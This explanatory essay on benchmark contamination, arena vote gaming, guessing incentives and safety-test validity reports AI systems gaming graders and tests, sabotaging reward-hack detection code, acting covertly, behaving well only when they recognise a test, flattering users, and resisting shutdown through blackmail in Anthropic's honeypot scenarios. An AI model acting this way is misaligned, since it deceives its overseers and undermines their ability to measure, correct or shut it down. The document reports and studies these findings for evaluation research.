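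Changing the starting code can matter even more. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested five leading agents on continuing from code that another agent had left. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 72.2% of DeepSWE tasks from the normal starting point and 20.0% from the altered ones. All five agents did worse, whichever of three earlier agents had left the code. The drop may only mean that unfinished work is harder to take over, as it often is for human programmers. The agents also ranked differently than on the original DeepSWE tasks, so the altered tasks seem to require partly different skills.

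Testing models that finished training before DeepSWE appeared would help separate familiarity from difficulty. If those models lost 10 points on the altered tasks, only about 6 points of Kimi's 16-point drop would need another explanation. But the older models would have to solve enough of the original tasks for their scores to have room to fall. Human programmers could also try both versions, as people did with GSM1k's arithmetic problems. A better control would be to write two versions of each task at the outset, publish one at random and keep the other private. Neither set would then be harder on average, so if models later scored lower on the private set, that would be good evidence of familiarity.

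Even if familiarity caused the entire drop, both models kept about four fifths of their original success rate. They can't have been only repeating stored patches, because the altered tasks require different ones. But most of each task stayed the same, so a model that remembered the original solution could still use much of it. So neither 62.5% nor 68.0% reliably measures what the models can do on unfamiliar work.

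### Rules that the agent was never given

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a version of Kimi K3, which came out in July, with further post-training. Comparing the two models is useful because differences between them are likely to come from the later training.

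In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), a technical report that has not been peer-reviewed, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, K3.1 Pro stated a rule that existed only in the hidden tests as if it were part of its instructions, while K3 never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro still applied the original rule.

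This evidence avoids the main weakness of the MaxxBench comparison. A harder task can explain why an agent fails, but not why it follows a specific rule that the task doesn't include and even contradicts.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated this work, using Terminal-Bench 4.0 and one attempt per task. In one setting the agent solved the task normally, and in the other the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning so that it would continue by listing its instructions. Another model then judged whether the agent had stated a rule from the hidden tests that it could not have read in the task. In normal solving, the judge also checked that the rule had not appeared in earlier tool output.

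| Tasks with a suspected hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When led to list its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

The counts are uncertain because they depend on an automatic judge, which could mistake a sensible guess for recall. The researchers call the cases "candidates". In one task, the agent had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed the lowest and highest notes for all four voices exactly as they appeared in the hidden tests, although the task didn't provide them. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for these voices, so a model might have supplied some of them from general knowledge without seeing the tests. That explanation is less likely for a match on all four, but still possible.

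Kimi K3's results roughly indicate how often guesses and judging errors cause false alarms. Its 9.1% rate in the second setting suggests that a few of K3.1 Pro's 34 cases may be mistaken, but not most. That setting also encourages models to make up instructions, so the lower rate during normal solving better indicates how agents behave in use.

One case from normal solving shows how recall might affect a score. The task was to calculate the beta radioactivity of a food sample. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to make it, but left it out after deciding that the instructions forbade it. The task contained no such instruction, and the hidden test accepted the agent's answer.

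Nobody outside Moonshot knows how the rules got into the model. The training data might have included the test files, or solutions and discussions that mentioned them. Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's tasks could also have taught the model which details the tests reward without showing it the test files. Moonshot has apparently not responded publicly to the finding.

It is also unclear how many points the recalled rules added. The score table Moonshot released with K3.1 Pro lists the model at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The agent is suspected of recalling rules on 14% of tasks, which could account for that lead only if it would have failed at least half of those tasks without them. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark for scientific work, Astra leads by 68.1% to 38.1%. That might mean K3.1 Pro's skill with terminals is narrow, or only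 that Astra knows more science.

### Base models that write out the test

The same paper also tested four base models for exposure to the benchmark in pretraining. People usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a question, and they stop it once it has answered. The researchers instead let the models keep writing. A base model will normally make up more questions and answers in the same form, but some of these models wrote out other questions from the benchmark's test set with the right answers, sometimes in the order of the original file.

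The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote the whole question, all the answer options and the stored answer. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. For programming tasks, the model had to reproduce the stored solution, so a different working program did not count. Such a match is much stronger evidence of leakage than a low score on reworded questions, because the prompt did not contain the leaked item.

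The model with the most leaked items, introduced in Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), wrote out 96.3% of the problems in the Python benchmark HumanEval, including the typo "examble" in a comment. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 base model wrote out 73.8%, while base models from DeepSeek and Tencent wrote out less than 10%.

The matching rule works less well on WinoGrande, which pairs sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often produce the other. All four models "leaked" 12% to 15% of the benchmark, but the researchers do not count this as evidence of exposure.

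To estimate how far scores depended on the leaked items, they calculated an Anti-Hack score:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers to items with no detected leak ÷ all items.

Suppose a test has 100 items, of which 40 have leaked. The model answers all 40 correctly and 50 of the other 60, so its ordinary score is 90%. Its Anti-Hack score, which gives no credit for leaked items, is 50%. If the model had never seen the leaked items, it could have solved anywhere from none to all 40 of them, so its score would have been between 50% and 90%. The Anti-Hack score is the bottom of that range. This assumes that the search found every leaked item and that training on them did not help with the rest. If either assumption is false, the uncontaminated score could be below 50%.

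For ERNIE the lower bound is often very far from a reasonable estimate. The last column below is a calculation from the published figures.

| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Items leaked | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

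On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 86% of the items it did not write out right, so its ordinary score may be only a few points too high, not 74. Exposure seems to have made more difference on the harder questions in GPQA, where ERNIE got 76% of the leaked items right and 50% of the others. The other three base models scored between 47% and 51% on all of GPQA, so ERNIE's lead disappears when the leaked items are excluded. These estimates could still be too favourable to ERNIE, because it may have seen some items that it did not write out in full.

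The Anti-Hack score also depends on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval but has more thorough tests and different stored solutions. ERNIE reproduced nearly all the questions on both benchmarks but rarely reproduced the stored solutions from HumanEval+. Its Anti-Hack score is 3.7% on HumanEval and 78.7% on HumanEval+.

The adjustment lowers ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models. The researchers fairly describe this as the disappearance of ERNIE's lead, but it does not mean ERNIE is the weakest of the four. ERNIE had the highest score on MATH-500, where the search found no complete leaks in any model.

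Baidu offers the model as a starting point for others to train, so its exposure could also mislead later researchers. If someone trains it further and its HumanEval scores rise, the training might only be drawing out memorised solutions, as Wu and colleagues suspected had happened with the Qwen2.5 models. Baidu does not appear to have replied to the paper.

### Whether agents have become better programmers

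These findings cast doubt on particular scores, but they do not rule out real progress. In Moonshot's table, six recent models score between 66.9% and 77.0% on DeepSWE, and *SWE-Touch* reports that the benchmark's reference patches average 730 lines. An agent cannot solve these tasks by recalling old fixes, because the projects' histories contain none for them. The scores are less conclusive for models trained after the tasks became public. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in which kinds of task developers want to train on, so independent results on new tasks would be more convincing.

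Some of the skill does seem to carry over from one kind of coding work to another. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised agents' harnesses, the programs around the models, to do better on terminal tasks. They then tested eight of the resulting versions on DeepSWE without further changes. Seven of the eight could solve more DeepSWE tasks than the harness they started from, though several versions became slightly less consistent from one attempt to the next. On a set of more general tasks, seven of the eight could solve fewer. The experiment left the models' weights unchanged, but tuning for one benchmark still helped on another.

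Kimi K3.1 Pro also seems to have improved in real use, despite the evidence of recall. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports results from Agent Arena. Agent Arena estimates how much better or worse than average a model does in people's own work sessions, using signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better than average over more than 17,500 sessions, while K3 had been 0.9% better. Reliability in running commands rose from 4.5% below average to 7.9% above.

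Hidden rules from Terminal-Bench would rarely help with such requests. Users may be satisfied with work that contains mistakes, and developers can train for Agent Arena too. The simplest explanation is still that Moonshot's further training both made the model more useful and exposed it to test content. We can't tell from its Terminal-Bench score how much the training did of each.

Results are weaker on Google's Android Bench, which sets agents long jobs such as building an app. IT之家's *谷歌更新安卓 AI 开发基准榜单* reports pass rates of 24.0% for K3.1 Pro and 17.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although the two models used different harnesses. K3.1 Pro still did better than GPT-6 Astra, so its strength in coding is not confined to Terminal-Bench. It completed 82.3% of each job on average, so most of its attempts got far but did not meet every requirement.

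A patch that passes all the tests may still be unacceptable to a software project's maintainers, who also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and avoids causing problems elsewhere in the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review patches that agents from 2024 and 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR estimated in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

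The agents could not revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor normally would, so the result does not show that they couldn't write acceptable patches. In Messick's terms, the tests underrepresent the construct, because they leave out much of what makes a patch good. Rewarding an agent only for passing them does not encourage the other qualities of a good patch, and may teach it to look for shortcuts in other work too.

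## Scoring rules that teach general habits

A scoring rule can reward general habits as well as success at particular tasks. Users who vote for the more flattering of two answers reward flattery, whatever they asked about. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing, and a faulty automatic grader rewards cheating. A model could carry any of these habits into ordinary use.

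### Ranking models by votes

LMArena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Visitors can therefore test models on requests that no benchmark designer would have thought of. But someone who asks a factual question may not know which answer is right, and may choose the more convincing one.

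The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also produces rankings in sports and games. It gives each model a positive strength, π, and assumes that

probability that model A beats model B = π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B)).

A model with a strength of 3 should therefore beat a model with a strength of 1 in 75% of their contests. Because the method estimates all the strengths together, a win over a strong opponent counts for more, and the site can compare two models that have never been matched against each other. The published scores use a scale like chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

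*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test unreleased versions of a model on the site under code names and then publish only the score of the version they released. It counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

On any benchmark, choosing the best of many scores favours lucky versions. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't really differ. That is true, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have overstated the model's standing,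 because the copies were equally good.

The two sides also disagree about how much luck adds to a score. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead wins less than 52% of the time, so if this estimate is right, luck matters little except among closely ranked models.

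Real differences between variants don't shrink with more votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two different release candidates of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. A developer who tries 27 versions and keeps the favourite may well end up with a model that voters like more. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether the favourite is also the best depends on which qualities voters reward.

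### Training on arena conversations

Developers can also train on the site's data, because they receive many of the requests that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month.

To estimate how much such data help, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying the share of arena conversations in the training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

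| Arena data in the training mixture | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the arena. But MMLU is a poor test of that claim, because better answers to open-ended requests would not necessarily help a model choose between four options. The arena data also replaced other training data, including some for mathematics and code, which might explain the drop. A better test would use open-ended requests from people who don't visit the site.

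LMArena makes a different objection, that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the result does not apply to the arena itself. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with the arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on arena data, since the training could teach it to write answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people would. The experiment does show that modest fine-tuning can greatly change how well a model does on this kind of request, but not how much of the change was in style and how much in substance.

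### Llama 4 Maverick

Voters can rate two versions of a model very differently, as they did with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta released Maverick in April 2025, it ranked second on LMArena, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the ranked model was not the one people could download. Meta had said in its announcement that the score of 1417 came from an "experimental chat version".

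LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The standard version later entered the ranking and came 32nd.

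The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the list had nearly equal scores. On Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which ranks models by an index of many benchmarks, the released version was 15th of 101 models when it came out. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable. Still, the released version seems to have been a fairly capable model that did not answer the way voters preferred.

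The Decoder also reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven results on early technical problems. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, adds that LeCun had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models for years. His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can use a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions.

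### What voters reward

LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the arena, introduced "style control" to try to measure how much style affects the votes. It adds four features of the answers to the statistical model: length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the calculation attributes those wins to length and lowers the scores of long-winded models. With style control, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth.

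Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added two features to the ranking calculation: the number of emoji and the tone of the answer, which a Gemini model classified. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. After the change, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

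These results are observational, so they can't establish that a cheerful tone itself wins votes. Models may write more cheerfully when their answers are good. Length has the same problem, as Arena acknowledges, because an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better. Correcting for length could then penalise quality. Showing voters the same answer in several styles would separate the effect of style from that of quality. Some users also prefer a friendly answer for its own sake, and for them the friendlier model is an improvement.

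Flattery is more serious, because a user who wants an honest opinion does not benefit from agreement. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. Developers use such ratings for reinforcement learning, so a model can learn to agree with users.

This seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, with ratings from ChatGPT users instead of LMArena votes. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update included other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. But the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations on all kinds of subjects, so the model's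 general disposition had changed.

LMArena has since tightened its rules. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a developer that wants an early ranking to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Scores from anonymous testing remain preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several variants and still receive conversation data from tests of unreleased models. The rules should prevent another substitution like Maverick's and reduce the effect of luck, but a developer can still train a model to suit voters' tastes.

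### Why guessing pays

Flattery pleases human judges, but guessing can raise a model's score even when a program does the grading and ignores style. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements by a model. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. In one of its examples, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

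"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations first arise in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from other people's. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards.

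Post-training could then teach the model to admit ignorance, but it often fails to. The proposed explanation is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and zero for abstaining, so answering is better even when p is 1%. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

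Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular evaluations, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

They propose to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

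p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 50% confident should then expect 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 if it answers, so it does better to abstain. The table shows the expected score for answering at several levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
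|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

School exams have long used similar rules. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which set the threshold at 20%, the success rate of a blind guess. Kalai and colleagues want much higher thresholds in the benchmarks that developers already care about. A separate test of hallucination would have little influence if every prominent benchmark continued to reward guessing.

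### Objections to the guessing argument

The argument shows what would maximise a score, but a benchmark can change a model only if the model's developers train for it or use it to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results, so they have not measured how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. IFEval is also one of their weaker examples. It has right-or-wrong grading, but "I don't know" is not a sensible reply to a request for fewer than 487 words, so the benchmark does little to encourage invented facts.

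Other causes may matter as much. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about grading but adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on their preferences could encourage bluffing even if every benchmark's scoring rules changed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, though this result is less discouraging if the model may abstain.

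The proposed penalty also works only if the model can judge its own chances of being right, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues, whose work *The System Hallucination Scale* cites, found that larger models judged their chances reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* emphasises that models systematically overestimate their accuracy. With a penalty of 3, a model that believes it is 80% likely to be right will answer, expecting to gain 0.2 points on average. If its true chance is 50%, it will lose 1 point on average.

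Stating the threshold in the instructions could also teach a model to abstain only when a question mentions a penalty, and people who use chatbots seldom mention one. The speech recognition models that omitted words only on certain recordings show that a model can tie a habit to a cue. To find out whether training with penalties had produced a general habit, researchers would have to ask questions that don't mention scoring.

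Kalai and colleagues also note that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") miss some differences between answers. A biography may contain one false statement or twenty, and a useful answer may hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant.

### Evidence that changed scoring changes answers

When OpenAI published the paper, it also compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is 2 points more accurate, but if each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. Both would have done better by never answering, which would score 0, because small models do poorly on these questions.

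The comparison shows that two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they guess. A scoring rule may not have caused the difference, since the models differed in many other ways.

*Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Mehul Damani and colleagues, comes closer to a direct test. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to state a confidence with each answer. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence lost 0.81 points, while one given with 50% confidence lost 0.25. Compared with training that rewarded only correct answers, this method made the stated confidence more reliable without lowering accuracy.

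The improvement also appeared on kinds of questions the models had not practised, which is good evidence that a scoring rule can teach a fairly general way of answering. But the models learned to report a number when asked for one, which is different from volunteering "I don't know" in a conversation. The researchers also put the rule into the training reward, whereas a new rule for a public benchmark would work only indirectly, by changing what developers choose to train for.

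### From cheating graders to other misconduct

Guessing is still an attempt at the right answer, but reward hacking can involve exploiting the grader instead of attempting the task, as when the instruction-following models filled their answers with bold keywords. Two studies from 2025 examined whether a model that learns to exploit a grader also behaves worse in unrelated situations.

For *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues wrote more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each example, the request described a crude grading method, and the response exploited it while doing the task badly. They then used these examples for supervised fine-tuning of four models, including GPT-4.1 and two sizes of the open model Qwen3.

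The models went on to exploit graders in new settings. Given a choice, they chose less knowledgeable graders, and when they had to write their own reward function, they made it give high rewards. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It sometimes gave users dangerous advice, described wanting to rule as a dictator, and tried to avoid being shut down. Versions trained on ordinary good responses to the same requests did not change in this way.

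The experiment shows that harmless cheating can affect a model's wider behaviour, but it taught the cheating by example. In real development, a model is more likely to discover a fault in the grader through reinforcement learning. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* studied that process with programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The researchers chose tasks whose automatic graders had known weaknesses and told the model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through additional training documents, so that it would discover them sooner.

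The model learned to cheat, and its scores on tests of other misconduct worsened at about the same time. In about half its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims from its developers. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had not trained it on either behaviour.

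Preventing the cheating also prevented the spread to other misconduct. A more surprising remedy, which the researchers call *inoculation prompting*, was to add an instruction to the training tasks telling the model that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

The researchers think a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with dishonest people, so when training rewards it for cheating against its instructions, it also becomes more like such people in other ways. Permission to cheat breaks the association, much as bluffing in a card game doesn't make someone a liar. An earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues supports this view. GPT-4o began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on examples in which an assistant passed off insecure code as normal. The effect did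 not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

On this account, most benchmark-targeted training should not have such effects. A model that practises arithmetic problems or learns to put its answer on the last line is following its instructions. The danger arises when a grader has an exploitable fault, the model finds it, and training continues to reward the exploit. It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments. Anthropic deliberately chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the hints, and other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly because the tasks are private. Taylor and colleagues found similar results with different models and a different training method, which makes it less likely that the effect was peculiar to Anthropic's set-up.

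Anthropic also tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, which rewarded good behaviour in chat conversations. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have missed this. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better.

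## Safety tests: a changed disposition or a recognised test

Testing a model both in chat and as an agent can show that its safety training worked only in chat. Such testing may not expose a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

### What a better safety score can mean

Recognising a test does not help a model prove a theorem that is beyond its ability. But almost any capable model can refrain from lying, so an honesty test measures how the model behaves given its interpretation of the situation. A model that is honest only when it recognises a test can therefore score perfectly on the tests it recognises.

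Suppose a model lies in 20 of 100 test scenarios before safety training and in 1 afterwards. Its disposition may have changed, so that it now lies less everywhere. It may instead have become better at recognising tests, or more careful once it recognises one. Or it may have learned only how to act in scenarios like the practised ones, the same shallow generalisation seen in other benchmarks. These explanations imply different behaviour in unfamiliar scenarios.

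| What the training changed | New scenario that looks like a test | New scenario that looks like ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition in general | Better behaviour | Better behaviour |
| Behaviour when the model suspects a test | Better behaviour | Little change |
| Behaviour in scenarios like the practised ones | Little change | Little change |

An ordinary held-out test can rule out narrow learning, but it can distinguish a changed disposition from a recognised test only if the model mistakes the scenario for real use. Each of these explanations can also be partly true.

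*Evaluation awareness* is researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A language model could have it without planning to deceive anyone. Like the speech recognition models, it could be responding to a cue, associating artificial-looking scenarios with cautious answers.

### Training against covert action

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to train models not to *scheme*, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. They measured "covert actions" as a proxy for scheming, meaning cases where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

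The method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to read and reason about written principles before it acts. The principles forbid covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to share its reasoning with people. If the model can't comply, it should refuse openly and refer the matter to a person. The training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and included examples to stop the models from refusing ordinary requests, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*.

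The researchers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different people had built these tests independently of the training environments, using different methods and kinds of task. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Narrow learning probably does not explain a drop this large on such varied tests.

Test recognition is harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they did so more after the training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these thoughts from the reasoning, and less common when they inserted them. Awareness of testing therefore affected behaviour, and some of the improvement may not appear in real use.

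A rough calculation shows what awareness would have to do to explain the whole improvement. If s is the share of scenarios that a model recognises as tests, then

covert action rate = s × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not).

Before training, o3's overall rate was 13%. Awareness of being tested lowers the rate, so the rate in unrecognised scenarios was at least 13%. If training left that rate unchanged, the overall rate could fall to 0.4% only if o3 recognised at least about 97% of the tests (0.4 ÷ 13 is about 3%). That is a demanding condition, so the training probably changed more than awareness. This reasoning holds only if the scenarios o3 still failed to recognise were as tempting as the earlier ones. Counting how often a model mentions testing wouldn't settle the matter, since it may recognise a test without writing so.

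OpenAI also tested for deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. Anti-scheming training reduced deception in these conversations from 31.4% to 14.2%, a fall of 55%, compared with 97% for o3's covert actions. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. Evaluation awareness is one possible reason. Still, the fall on realistic requests is evidence that some of the change extends beyond elaborate tests.

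The researchers found that evaluation awareness also rose during ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities, which was unrelated to scheming. A new model's safety scores could therefore improve partly because its developer trained it to be more capable.

The Decoder also reports that some models still acted covertly after the training while citing the principles correctly, and that others misquoted the principles to justify their actions. When the researchers trained a model for safety and then trained it further for performance alone, deceptive actions increased again. So even a real change in disposition may not last through later training.

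### Practising the test or learning the reasons

After publishing its *agentic misalignment* test in 2025, Anthropic compared several kinds of safety training more directly. In one scenario from the test, a model acting as an agent in a fictional company was given information that someone was about to shut it down, along with the means to blackmail him. Anthropic deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and says they generally chose ethical options when some were available. The blackmail rates therefore don't measure how often models would misbehave in ordinary work.

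*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 on three such tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. These tests are *honeypots*, scenarios that give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before Anthropic published its original scenarios, so the model could not have read about them.

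As an obvious remedy, the researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained the model on responses that did not take the unethical option. In another version, they used the same scenarios but told the assistant to think carefully about rules and honesty while writing its responses, then removed this instruction before training. These responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong.

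A third dataset resembled the test much less. In it, a user facing the dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant gave a considered answer in line with the constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should think and behave. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour on the three honeypot tests.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
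| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good conduct with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The easiest comparison to interpret is between training on examples of good conduct with reasons and without them, because both sets used the same scenarios. Including reasons made a large difference even on the targeted test. Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, and used about 1/28 as much text.

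The advice data also produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on that assessment. This is the worst combination for a developer, because the test no longer detects a problem that is still present elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also warn of this risk when training directly on an evaluation.

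However, unfamiliar subject matter was not enough on its own. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to match the constitution more closely, and without that last step the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no additional training. So the advice data seem to have worked because the reasoning in them was good, and the unfamiliar subject matter shows mainly that the lesson could carry over to a different setting.

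Another experiment used training data even less like the test. Before teaching a base model to chat, the researchers trained it on generated documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers think Claude had been treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as fictional AIs often do. As evidence, they found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the original scores partly measured expectations the model had learned from fiction.

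The benefits of the documents and of good chat data lasted through Anthropic's later reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour. This is consistent with the erosion that The Decoder describes, because the training in that study rewarded only performance.

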